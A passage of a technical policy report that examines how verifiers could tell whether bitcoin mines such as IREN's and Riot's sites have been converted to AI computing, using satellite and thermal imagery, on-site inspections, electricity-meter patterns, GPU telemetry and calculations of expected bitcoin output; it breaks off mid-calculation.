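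In this kind of retrofit, workers remove the mining machines and their shelves, then install server racks, new power distribution and a fast network. They may also need to add air filters, chillers (refrigeration units) or backup power. The walls, roof and main power supply can stay, so the site could look much the same from outside. The best clues would be new cooling units or generators beside one of the sheds. If IREN adds neither, photographs taken before and after might show no difference.

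Besides the air-cooled retrofit at Prince George, IREN planned to install more than 4,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there with liquid cooling, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Live* (2025), a running report on the same results. In August 2026 The Energy Mag reported plans for liquid-cooled expansions in 2027 at all three Canadian sites, to use power still available there. A single campus could then contain some remaining ASICs, air-cooled GPUs in old sheds and liquid-cooled GPUs in new ones.

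Horizon 1 to 4, the four halls for Microsoft at Childress, are new buildings. From above, a verifier should be able to see cleared ground, foundations, steel frames and roofs, followed by rows of cooling equipment. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese news report on IREN's results, says that Horizon 1 took 14 months from groundbreaking in June 2025, but it gives the end date as November 2026, which would be 17 months. *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch*, a German article, says that Microsoft accepted the hall in August, which fits the shorter figure.

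The computers may not be ready when the building is finished. According to IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026), a design change at Childress set back IREN's revenue target. The change was a network upgrade to meet Microsoft's requirements. A mine would have no use for such an upgrade, and it couldn't be seen from the air because the cables run indoors.

IREN's recent figures suggest that halls can stand empty for a while during conversion. 金融界 reports that the company's operating AI capacity rose from 41 MW at the end of June 2026 to 93 MW at the end of September. Horizon 1 accounts for 50 of the extra 52 MW, so the retrofits added almost nothing in those three months. IREN's average hashrate fell from roughly 21 EH/s in the spring quarter to 8.8 EH/s in the summer quarter, which would free about 240 MW at 20 joules per trillion hashes. Some of that fall may be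 curtailment, but IREN seems to have removed machines well before their replacements were running. It had about 300 MW of AI capacity in the last stage of construction.

When a company discloses its AI capacity in megawatts, the number of chips can't be estimated reliably without knowing the model, because newer chips draw more power and do more work. IREN said in the November 2025 call that 140,000 GPUs would need about 460 MW, or 3.3 kW each, compared with Scher and Thiergart's 1.3 kW for an H100.

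### What cooling equipment shows from above

To tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A large mine has a substation but usually no generators, and a mine cooled by outside air needs no chillers or cooling towers.

New chillers and generators beside a known mine are therefore a good reason to ask what has changed, but they don't prove that AI chips have arrived, because an ordinary data centre needs them too. Their absence is also poor evidence of mining. Epoch notes that backup capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. Amazon's standard halls can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

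Epoch also uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, explained the choice in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*: information on power is often scarce, and cooling is a useful clue to it. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate each one's capacity from details such as the number and width of its fans. Epoch gives the calculation as

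IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the power for the computers and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for most others, gives the peak demand of the whole facility. By that rule, one of IREN's 50 MW Horizon halls could need about 70 MW in total.

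The method can be very accurate. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The estimate can also be far off if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

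Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a campus estimated at 500 MW, the range is about 360 to 700 MW. This is accurate enough to identify a very large data centre, but a verifier looking for 50 MW of AI chips inside a mine needs a much more accurate estimate. The model also doesn't suit a mine that blows outside air through its sheds, because there are no chillers to count.

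A more basic problem is that the estimate covers power, not the type of chip. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings that run hardware specialised for AI, but satellite images don't show that hardware. When no document names the chips, Epoch infers their type from what the owner was acquiring around that time. This is sensible for Google or Microsoft, but if a company owns both ASICs and GPUs, the verifier would have to assume which of them the site runs, which is what the verifier is trying to find out.

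Epoch estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's working AI computing capacity in early November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of this capacity. Riot has delivered 25 MW to AMD at Rockdale, well below that size.

### Photographs of construction and a classifier

Satellite photographs are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. But a satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis,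 aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permission for 15.

In both cases, analysts checked a claim against something they could see or count outdoors. The same approach would work well for the Horizon halls, where IREN's schedule can be compared with the state of the buildings. It would be much less useful at Prince George, where most of the conversion takes place under an existing roof. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a data centre is complete, there may be little activity to see apart from vehicles, which mostly indicate that staff are there.

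Software can search many more images than a human analyst can. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to find data centres in satellite pictures. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that level (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Cooling equipment provides a physical reason to expect a drop at about that size. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers usually make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster of H100s would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. At 1 MW the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and at 100 kW the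 whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container.

These results are encouraging for finding data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis. A perfect score on a small sample also leaves uncertainty, because a classifier that found 30 sites out of 30 could still have a true miss rate close to 10%.

Checking a mining claim requires a different test, because the verifier already knows where the building is and learns nothing new from a classifier that labels it a data centre. Researchers would need to test the software on images of working mines and AI halls, including retrofitted sheds, and count how often it mistook one for the other. Containers would make this harder, because miners use them too. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others, and their doubt applies even more to a mine that has installed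 AI chips in its existing building.

### What a thermal image can add

In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company that photographs heat from space, released a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 metres of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale. SatVu said the image showed activity in the cooling systems, substations and parts of the site with high electrical load. SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot's mine, which can draw about 700 MW, is in Rockdale.

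SatVu described the picture as near real time, but it was already old. It came from the satellite HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu released the picture before January 2026, when Riot announced AMD's lease at Rockdale, so whichever Rockdale mine it shows, it can't show how AMD's AI hall differs from the mining halls around it.

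Mining and AI computing would be hard to tell apart even in a recent thermal image. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, whether they are mining or training a model, so 50 MW of ASICs and 50 MW of GPUs release about the same amount. A thermal camera may show whether the heat leaves through a shed's exhaust fans or through outdoor chillers, but this reveals only the cooling design. An air-cooled GPU retrofit could look like a mine, and a mine that immerses its machines in fluid and uses outdoor coolers could look like an AI hall.

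Thermal images are more useful for checking claims about which buildings are in use. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that a wide view can show whether a whole facility is running or only certain sections, and that closer views can pick out the substations and cooling systems under load. The company also claims, in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, that it can often detect a data centre starting up days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu sells these images, so an independent test would be useful, but the principle is sound. If a hall is giving off a lot of heat, that casts doubt on an operator's claim that it is empty.

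Several images taken over time could also help check a site like Prince George. Heat from one shed might disappear while workers remove its ASICs and return when the GPUs start up. Repairs or a period of high electricity prices could produce a similar gap, so the verifier would still have to find out which machines were running afterward.

### What an inspector can settle on site

A person inside the hall can usually identify the machines within minutes. Most ASIC miners are small, identical boxes that sit on open shelves, each with large fans and one network cable. GPU servers stand in racks with thick bundles of network cable, and the newest racks also have hoses for liquid coolant. An inspector can read the model numbers, open a sample of machines to check them, and see whether they are running, which none of the overhead methods can do.

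The inspector can then compare the power the machines should draw with the power the hall uses. Ten thousand Antminer S21s draw about 35 MW. If the hall is using 50 MW, fans and other equipment are unlikely to account for the remaining 15 MW, and the inspector should ask where it goes. This comparison needs a power reading for the individual hall, because a campus-wide figure would include everything else on the site.

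If an inspector finds only ASICs in a hall, no significant training run is under way there at the time of the visit. If there are GPUs, their model and network connections can show whether they are capable of a large training run, but the inspector can't tell by looking whether a GPU is training a model, running one for users or mining a smaller coin. Seeing a room of working ASICs also doesn't tell the inspector which pool receives their hashes or who gets paid.

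On a large campus, most of the difficulty is in checking enough of the site. Suppose a site has 20 similar halls and one of them contains AI chips. An inspector who picks five halls at random has a 25% chance of visiting the right one, and needs to visit 19 for a 95% chance. If the AI chips were instead spread evenly across the site and made up one machine in 20, a random sample of 59 machines would give the same 95% chance of finding one. AI operators generally keep their chips close together because they need fast links, so visiting every hall is much more reliable than sampling a few.

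At Rockdale, the 25 MW delivered to AMD is less than 4% of the roughly 700 MW that Riot's mine can draw. In June 2026, Loadline still listed the type of building that housed AMD's chips as an open question. An inspector could answer it in an afternoon by asking to see the hall. To establish that there was no other AI hall, the inspector would need to walk through every building on the campus and see a plan showing where the power goes.

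Inspectors can use imagery to decide where to start. Wasil and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite pictures to assess what states say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. At a mixed campus, a recent thermal image could reveal halls that are hot but missing from the operator's account, and ordinary photographs could show which sheds have new chillers or generators.

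Even so, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that inspecting the halls an operator declares does not show what is elsewhere on a campus. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the layout of AI data centres as they are built, and combining overhead images with inspections of suspect sites. Checks during construction suit a new hall like Horizon 1, but they are no longer possible at an old mine, which was finished long before anyone thought of looking for AI chips there.

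An inspection also goes out of date. Before the retrofits at Prince George began, a visitor to the halls there would have correctly reported only mining machines. Baker and colleagues propose cameras in AI data centres to make sure nobody moves or tampers with the chips. At a mine, cameras covering the doors and the machine rows could warn a verifier when someone starts removing the ASICs.

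## What the electricity meter can show

An inspector's findings go out of date, but an electricity meter can keep recording after the inspector leaves. It shows how the site's power draw changes from moment to moment, and these changes differ between mining and AI training.

### Steady mines and pulsing training runs

A mining machine never has to wait for another one, so its power draw stays nearly constant. Small fluctuations at individual machines mostly cancel out across a large site. Suppose each of 10,000 Antminer S21s varied independently and at random by 350 watts, a tenth of its normal draw. The total variation grows only with the square root of the number of machines, so the site's draw would vary by about 350 × √10,000 watts, or 35 kilowatts, which is 0.1% of its 35 MW.

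*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the same steadiness at real mines. This report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers, includes more than six months of data from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. In normal conditions the mines' demand varies little, because miners want to run their machines as much as they can. Hot or cold weather changes the power needed for cooling, but some operators report that their whole site uses only 4% more electricity than the machines alone.

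AI chips in a training run work in sync because none can continue until they have exchanged results. Meier and colleagues divide each cycle into four parts. Power use rises while the model makes predictions from the data and falls while the software measures the errors. It rises again while the chips calculate how much each of the model's adjustable numbers contributed to those errors, and falls while they adjust the numbers. Thousands of chips do this at the same time, so their rises and falls add up instead of cancelling.

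*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to protect the grid from power swings, reports that an H100's draw falls by 80% within milliseconds when the chips pause to exchange data. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates how large the swing could be for a whole cluster. It assumes that each H100 alternates between 700 and 100 watts and that the power supplies waste a tenth of the electricity, so the draw from the grid changes by 600 ÷ 0.9, or 667 watts per chip. For 100,000 chips this comes to 67 MW, about half the total draw Scher and Thiergart expect for such a cluster. The swings repeat at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds.

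The 67 MW estimate assumes that every chip drops to idle at once, so the real swing is probably smaller. Meier and colleagues put the baseline of an AI training site at 60–70% of its peak, which allows swings of 30–40% of peak. They also warn that many racks together can produce a different pattern from a single rack. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) uses illustrative load patterns because real data on these fluctuations is lacking. The swings of individual chips are therefore much better documented than those of whole sites.

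Training runs also have longer interruptions. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and the chips may have to wait while it saves. If one machine fails, the whole run stops. Meier and colleagues estimate that this can remove 30–50% of a site's active load almost instantly, and that a run may stop and restart tens of times a day. At a mining site with 10,000 machines, one failure reduces the load by only 3.5 kilowatts because the others keep running.

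When a training run is spread over several data centres, a fault at one can make the others pause too. Sudden drops in power use at distant sites in the same second would be suspicious if the sites had not shared a grid fault or price rise. But a mining company can also switch off several sites at once, so the verifier would need to ask the operator what happened.

### What slow readings hide

ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) describes both data centres and mines as using huge amounts of electricity at a consistent level around the clock. This description and engineers' concerns about swings in power use during AI training can both be right, because they apply to different lengths of time.

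Suppose a training cluster draws 130 MW for four seconds, drops to 63 MW for one second while its chips exchange data, and then repeats the cycle. Each hourly reading averages 720 of these cycles, so every reading is about 117 MW and the graph looks as flat as a mine's. A failure that cut the load by 40% for five minutes might be faintly visible, because it would lower that hour's average by about 3%, but a mine could produce the same dip by switching off a few containers for repairs.

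A meter must take more than two readings per cycle to trace a repeating swing in power draw. The fastest training swings in the resonance study repeat about three times a second, so tracing them takes more than about six readings a second. The table shows roughly what a verifier could see at different reading rates if the site has no equipment that evens out its draw.

| Time between readings | Training run | Mine |
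|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Individual cycles of computing and exchanging data | Nearly level draw |
| 1 minute | Many of the stops and restarts after failures | Shutdowns and restarts as they happen |
| 1 hour | Nearly level draw, perhaps with small dips | Longer shutdowns, such as those during expensive hours |
| 1 month | Total energy only | Total energy only |

Grid operators also want faster readings, because large computing sites can disturb the grid. ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* calls for high-resolution meters at each large facility as well as on the lines that feed it. A verifier could use the same meters, which might be easier to get installed for grid reliability than for an AI agreement.

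### Shutdowns when electricity is expensive

Curtailment is easier to check than training swings because it can last for hours. A miner loses money whenever a megawatt-hour costs more than the coins it can earn, so the price at which a mine should switch off is

break-even price per megawatt-hour = hashprice per EH/s per day ÷ (24 × machine efficiency in J/TH)

The formula works because machines that use 1 J/TH draw 1 MW per EH/s. At the late-2026 hashprice, the threshold is about $97 per MWh for a mine with 15-joule machines, $73 with 20-joule machines and $49 with older 30-joule machines. A verifier who knows the machine model can compare these thresholds with the local electricity price and the site's hourly draw.

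Texas is a good place for this test. Meier and colleagues report that most miners shut down on their own when electricity costs more than the coins are worth. Most of those in ERCOT also take part in a programme that pays them to use less power when it is scarce. These payments can be large, as Riot's credits show. Mines can move between 1% and 100% of their load in 20 seconds to 20 minutes, although some need several hours' notice.

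An AI operator has much less reason than a miner to switch off when electricity prices are high. IREN's recent GPU cloud contracts bring in about $2,300 for each megawatt-hour the computers use. At that rate, a 100 MW AI hall would lose about $230,000 in revenue for each hour it was shut down, compared with $7,300 for a mine of the same size with 20-joule machines. The electricity price would have to reach about 30 times the mine's threshold before the AI hall's electricity cost as much as the hall earned.

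The building's owner may also be unable to accept payments for flexible power use. Customers who rent space for their own computers decide what those computers do, and their contracts often require the owner to keep the power on. A tenant on terms like those at Corsicana would save only its power bill by shutting down.

The power a site keeps using during a shutdown limits how many other computers can be running at that time. Meier and colleagues found that some mines prefer to cut only 80% of their load but can cut 95% if necessary. If a 500 MW site cuts 95%, the remaining 25 MW could run at most about 19,000 H100s at Scher and Thiergart's rate. If it cuts only 80%, the remaining 100 MW could run about 77,000. Cooling and other basic equipment will use some of the remaining power, but usually only a few percent of a mine's load.

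But a deep shutdown doesn't prove that a site has no AI chips, because developers can pause a training run and resume it later. Meier and colleagues consider training one of the more promising kinds of AI work for flexible electricity use. They describe a small demonstration in which Emerald AI, Nvidia, the Arizona utility Salt River Project and the research institute EPRI reduced power use by pausing jobs and slowing chips. Grid operators and regulators increasingly require this flexibility from large new sites, so it may become common.

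Frequent, deep shutdowns that follow the electricity price are still good evidence of mining, since they would be very expensive for an AI company. A site that never shuts down is harder to interpret, because a miner may have a fixed-price contract that doesn't let it resell unused power, or may be in a region where prices rarely rise above the threshold. A verifier also shouldn't rely on public emergency alerts to know when a miner had reason to curtail, because ERCOT issued none during the January 2026 storm, according to its *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

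### Daily patterns at sites that serve AI users

Running a finished model for its users, known as inference, produces another kind of load, with requests arriving in bursts. Meier and colleagues warn that its power use can drop by 80–90% in under a second. In a large data centre, these swings should partly even out, because chips answering different users don't all have to pause at the same time.

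Over a whole day, inference may be easier to distinguish from mining than training is. In ERCOT's data, demand from cloud computing sites tends to follow total grid demand, while demand from data storage sites is steadier. If AI services follow the same pattern as cloud computing, they will draw the most power when people are busy and electricity is often expensive, which is when a mine has the most reason to shut down. Hourly readings would be enough to show the difference.

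This doesn't work for every inference site, because an operator can flatten the load by running non-urgent jobs at night or serving users in several time zones. An agreement that limits only training might allow inference, but an operator who claimed to be mining would still have made a false statement. The same GPUs might also be able to train a model later.

### Voltage dips

When a power line fails, the voltage nearby can drop for a fraction of a second before protective equipment isolates the fault. Mines often respond by sharply cutting the power they draw. *Engaging with Large Loads* (Gravois, 2025), an article by an ERCOT engineer, lists 24 faults since November 2023 in which large electronic loads, all of them mines, reduced their demand by 102 to 432 MW. Mining machines may stop computing once the voltage falls below about 75% of normal, because their power supplies can no longer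 give them steady power.

A mining machine stores little energy to carry it through a voltage dip. In laboratory tests that Meier and colleagues cite, an Antminer S19 Pro kept working at anything from 66% to 130% of its rated voltage, but could survive a complete loss of voltage for only 9.5 milliseconds. The electronic drives that control cooling equipment can also be the weak point. They caused one mine to trip three times, and changing their settings fixed the problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, announced a review of mines' behaviour in *Incident Review Posted* (2026).

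This may not be a reliable way to tell mines from data centres. ERCOT had not identified a large traditional data centre that cut its draw in the same way. But according to Gravois, data centres usually keep computing by switching to batteries or backup generators, and ERCOT didn't know whether they had stayed connected or had switched over without it noticing.

An event in Virginia has since made the distinction much weaker. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data centres disconnected after a single line failed, according to PJM, the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States. It was the largest such event PJM had experienced, and two earlier ones each involved about 1,500 MW. A meter at the grid connection would have shown the load disappearing, much as it does when a mine trips.

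The Virginia data centres moved to backup generators, so their computers could keep working, while the machines at a mine without backup power stop. A second meter next to the computers would show whether they had kept running. Even this may not identify a training site. Meier and colleagues note that an AI data centre that saves its work regularly may not need batteries, so its computers could also stop.

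Some factories also trip during dips. Utility Dive describes an industrial site on the Texas coast that repeatedly dropped 400–700 MW between 2020 and 2023, until changes to its controls reduced the problem. ERCOT's new rules, in force since August 2026, require large computing facilities to stay connected through brief, ordinary disturbances, with exemptions for some older ones. As more mines comply, verifiers will have fewer sudden drops to study, but old records will still help them check how a site behaved before a conversion.

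### Power smoothing

Swings in power draw during AI training can damage generators if they push the grid back and forth at a frequency it is sensitive to. *EasyRider* reports that some new data centre projects have been refused because of the instability training could cause. AI companies therefore have a legitimate reason to install equipment that smooths their power draw, but smoothing also removes the pattern a verifier would look for.

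Batteries and capacitors can smooth the draw by absorbing energy when the chips pause and releasing it when they start again. Capacitors respond quickly and can charge and discharge millions of times, while batteries hold more energy and can smooth longer changes. With the hardware proposed in *EasyRider*, a rack's power can suddenly fall by 80% while its draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds.

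Software can do something similar by giving the chips extra work while they wait for data. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that this "completely mitigated" the training pulses in a test on a very large training cluster. A steady reading from a fast meter is therefore weak evidence that a site is mining, even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

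Smoothing equipment that can cover a pause of a few seconds may be too small to cover a ten-minute stop after a failure, so longer interruptions could still appear on the meter. An inspector who finds capacitors built into a mine's racks should also ask what they are for, because a mine's draw is already steady from second to second. Large batteries are less suspicious, because they can also help the grid cope when a mine starts up or shuts down quickly.

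### Several halls behind one meter

A steady mine can make a smaller AI hall on the same campus hard to detect from the total power draw. At Rockdale, for example, AMD has 25 MW beside a mine that can draw about 700 MW. If the AI hall's power swung by half, the total would change by 12.5 MW, or less than 2%. A fast, accurate meter might still detect a regular swing of that size against the mine's level draw if nothing smoothed it, but hourly readings would not.

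A shutdown wouldn't settle the matter either. After switching off its mining machines, the mine might still draw 1–2% of its load, or 7–14 MW, for basic equipment. If it cut its load by only 80%, it would still draw 140 MW. A 25 MW AI hall could easily go unnoticed in that range unless the verifier knew exactly which mining equipment was still on.

Separate meters for each hall would make both checks much stronger. Large mines already supply their machines through several transformers, which are natural places to install the meters. The verifier would also need to check the wiring to confirm that each meter measures all the electricity used in its hall and nothing else.

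Harmonics are another possible clue. These are distortions in the electric current at multiples of the grid's normal frequency, and different power supplies create different distortions. Tests cited by Meier and colleagues found that the Antminer S9, an older mining machine, distorts the current at every third multiple. But a common type of substation transformer traps these distortions inside the site, so a meter on the grid side can't record them. Researchers would need to compare mines and AI halls with similar transformers before a verifier could rely on harmonics.

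### Identifying work from chip readings

Another approach is to measure the chips themselves. It comes from supercomputing research, where Copos and Peisert in 2020 and Köhler and colleagues in 2021 studied whether a computer's power draw could identify the programs it was running. In 2019, Gangwal and colleagues used processor readings to find people secretly mining cryptocurrency on computers meant for other work.

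In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the approach on AI training. Once a second, they recorded nine of the readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves ("telemetry"), including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data going in and out. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work or idle chips. Only 36 of the runs were cryptocurrency mining.

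They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to detect whether a GPU was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right for about 62% of runs. It did almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty. When they tested it on a GPU model that was not in its training data, it was right at least 99.4% of the time, although the training data probably included many of the same programs running on other GPUs. Accuracy falls when an operator adapts the work to avoid detection, and was between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

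The program mislabelled about 3% of the readings from other work as training. At that rate, checking one GPU every 30 seconds would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help if the errors were random, but not if the program consistently mislabelled a particular kind of work. Mining was such a small part of the sample that the 3% figure is weak evidence of how often the program would mistake mining for training.

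The tests were also tiny compared with a real training run. They used about 117 GPU-hours in total, averaged five minutes per run, and never used more than eight GPUs at once. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one, because data passing between the chips provided more evidence. This is encouraging for large clusters, but someone would need to test it at that scale.

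*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, also at ICML in 2026, instead uses a program trained only on power readings from a GPU training Llama language models. The program measures how closely other work resembles those examples. Training Qwen, another family of language models, was a close match. Inference and training an image-recognition model were further away, and training BERT, an older language model, was borderline. This suggests that language-model training has a recognisable power pattern even on one chip, but the study doesn't test the larger power swings that occur when thousands of chips wait for each other.

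Neither study shows that a meter at the edge of a site could do the same. Rahman and Tajdari's program uses eight kinds of reading besides power, and it works only if the operator can't falsify them, which would require secure hardware on the chips. They also argue that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on it, so its energy use is hard to disguise. A verifier can use that difference only if they know how much text the chips have processed, which an electricity meter doesn't record.

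Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that identifying a chip's work from its power draw would probably be difficult if a determined state were trying to hide that work. They expected better results if the verifier could temporarily see the operator's code, because this would provide correctly labelled examples from the same machines. At a mine, a verifier could ask the operator to run its declared mining software for a day, record each hall's power draw, and compare later readings with that record. A match would be reassuring mainly in halls where inspectors had found only ASICs, since GPUs could show a similarly steady draw if their power use were smoothed.

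## How much bitcoin a claimed load should produce

A verifier can estimate from a site's electricity use how many bitcoin it should earn if it is mining as claimed. The average number of guesses needed to find a block is public, and the number of guesses per joule depends on the machine. If the site earns far fewer bitcoin than estimated, either its machines are less efficient than the verifier assumed or some of the electricity is going to something else.

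### From megawatts to coins

Take a site that draws 100 MW, where cooling and other equipment add 5% to what the mining machines use. The machines then draw 100 ÷ 1.05, or 95.2 MW. Their hashrate is

hashrate in EH/s = machine power in MW ÷ machine efficiency in J/TH

Dividing megawatts by joules per terahash gives exahashes per second, because a megawatt is a million joules a second and an exahash is a million terahashes. If the machines use 20 J/TH, the site's hashrate is 4.76 EH/s.

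The network aims to produce 144 blocks a day, each worth 3.125 new bitcoin, and a miner's expected share of them equals its share of the world's hashrate:

expected bitcoin per day = (site hashrate ÷ network hashrate) × 144 × 3.125, plus fees

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a network hashrate of 1,038.6 EH/s from 27 November 2026. The example site would have 0.46% of that and earn about 2.06 bitcoin a day excluding transaction fees, using about 1,160 megawatt-hours for each bitcoin. Fees had recently added only 0.61%, which would bring the daily total to 2.08.

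Nobody can count all the world's mining machines, so analysts estimate the network hashrate from how quickly blocks appear, which depends partly on luck. On a day when miners should find 144 blocks, chance typically moves the count by about 12, or 8%. Over a week, the typical error falls to about 3%.

A verifier can avoid this error by using the network's difficulty, a number that sets how rare a winning hash must be. It changes only once every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, and anyone can read it from the blockchain. Finding a block takes difficulty × 2^32 guesses on average, so

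expected bitcoin per day = hashes per second × 86,400 × 3.125 ÷ (difficulty × 2^32)

At the difficulty of 145.09 trillion that took effect on 27 November, a block takes about 6.2 × 10^23 guesses. The example site makes 4.1 × 10^23 guesses a day, so it should find 0.66 blocks a day, worth 2.06 bitcoin. This matches the first answer because 1,038.6 EH/s is the same difficulty converted into the hashrate that would produce one block every ten minutes.

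The first formula can be inaccurate between adjustments. From 14 to 27 November, blocks arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds on average, so there were 154.9 a day instead of 144. The example site should have earned 2.22 bitcoin a day. A verifier who used the network's average hashrate for those two weeks but assumed 144 blocks a day would have expected only 2.06.

The expected output also depends on the date, because mining difficulty changes. In late July the difficulty was 126.23 trillion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), a news article on miners' move to AI. The same site would have earned about 2.37 bitcoin a day then, 15% more than in late November, with the same machines and electricity. A verifier therefore has to match each day's electricity use with that day's difficulty.

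### Checking the formula against IREN

IREN publishes both its average hashrate and the number of coins it mines, so its results can test the second half of the calculation. The Block, citing the company's quarterly filing, reports that IREN mined 402 bitcoin from July to September 2026 at an average operating hashrate of 8.8 EH/s. The formula needs this average rather than the hashrate on the last day, which could have been quite different because IREN was removing machines throughout the period.

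The whole network was running at roughly 920 EH/s at about that time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*, which summarises a report by the investment firm CoinShares. Over the quarter's 92 days, the formula gives

92 × 450 × 8.8 ÷ 920 = 396 bitcoin

This is 1.5% below what IREN reported. Fees at November's rate would add about two coins, and rounding in the 8.8 EH/s figure could account for another two.

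Other estimates of the network hashrate change the expected output slightly. SalkunRakentaja's *Bitcoin-louhijoiden sähkö virtaa nyt tekoälylle* (2026), a Finnish article on the same shift to AI, gives 908 EH/s in July, which would make IREN's expected output 401 bitcoin. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* gives 868 EH/s for late July, which would raise the expected output to 420 bitcoin. The difficulty at that time corresponds to about 904 EH/s, so the lower estimate may reflect a short run of slow blocks.

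IREN's monthly results from 2025 show why a verifier can't judge a mine by its coins alone. IREN (2025) reported that its average hashrate rose 7% from May to June, from 38.4 to 41.1 EH/s, but the coins it mined fell slightly, from 627 to 620. June is a day shorter, and each unit of hashrate earned less per day. IREN's *August 2025 Monthly Update* (2025) shows that hashrate fell 3% from July to August, while coins fell 8%, from 728 to 668. A verifier who ignored changes in the rest of the network might have concluded that about 5% of IREN's power had gone to another use.

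The August update also includes assumptions for estimating future revenue, which can be applied to August itself. With a network of 928 EH/s and fees of 0.1 bitcoin a block, IREN's 44.0 EH/s should have earned 683 bitcoin, or 661 without fees. IREN reported 668 after its mining pool's fee, which is between the two estimates. The assumed 0.1 bitcoin in fees is probably too high, since it is about five times the average fees per block in November 2026.

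These checks support the formula but don't involve electricity, so a company could report consistent hashrate and coins while using much more power than its mining needed. For the step from power to hashrate, IREN has published an estimate that 50 EH/s would draw 765 MW if every machine ran all the time, or 15.3 MW per EH/s. In July 2025 IREN gave its machines' efficiency as 15 J/TH, which equals 15 MW per EH/s. The two figures agree if cooling and other equipment add about 2%. Both come from the company, so a verifier would still want to compare them with meter readings.

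A verifier could also mistakenly use a company's installed hashrate instead of the hashrate it achieves. IREN had 50 EH/s installed in August 2025 but averaged 44.0. Part of the shortfall came from summer curtailment and planned outages, including one for a power-line upgrade in British Columbia. A verifier who used 50 EH/s would have expected about 90 more coins than IREN earned. At 15.3 MW per EH/s, the missing 6 EH/s would have drawn about 92 MW. If a meter had shown the sites still drawing that power, the outages would not explain the missing coins.

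### Working backwards to unexplained power

The verifier can also start from the hashes and calculate how much electricity they required. Anything left over is the site's unexplained power:

unexplained power = metered power − (verified hashrate × machine efficiency × mining overhead) − declared hosting and its cooling

Verifying the hashrate requires evidence such as blocks, pool records and payouts, and a separate check must confirm that the machines on this site produced it.

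Suppose the operator of the 100 MW site can prove 4.76 EH/s and says its machines use 20 J/TH. Mining would then account for all of the site's electricity. But if the machines really use 18 J/TH, they draw only 85.7 MW. Adding 5% for cooling and other equipment brings this to 90 MW, which leaves 10 MW unexplained. The site earns the same number of coins in either case, so an inspector can't tell which figure is true from its mining income.

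At Scher and Thiergart's 1.3 kW per chip, 10 MW could run about 7,700 H100s. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. If the chips achieved 35% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total would be

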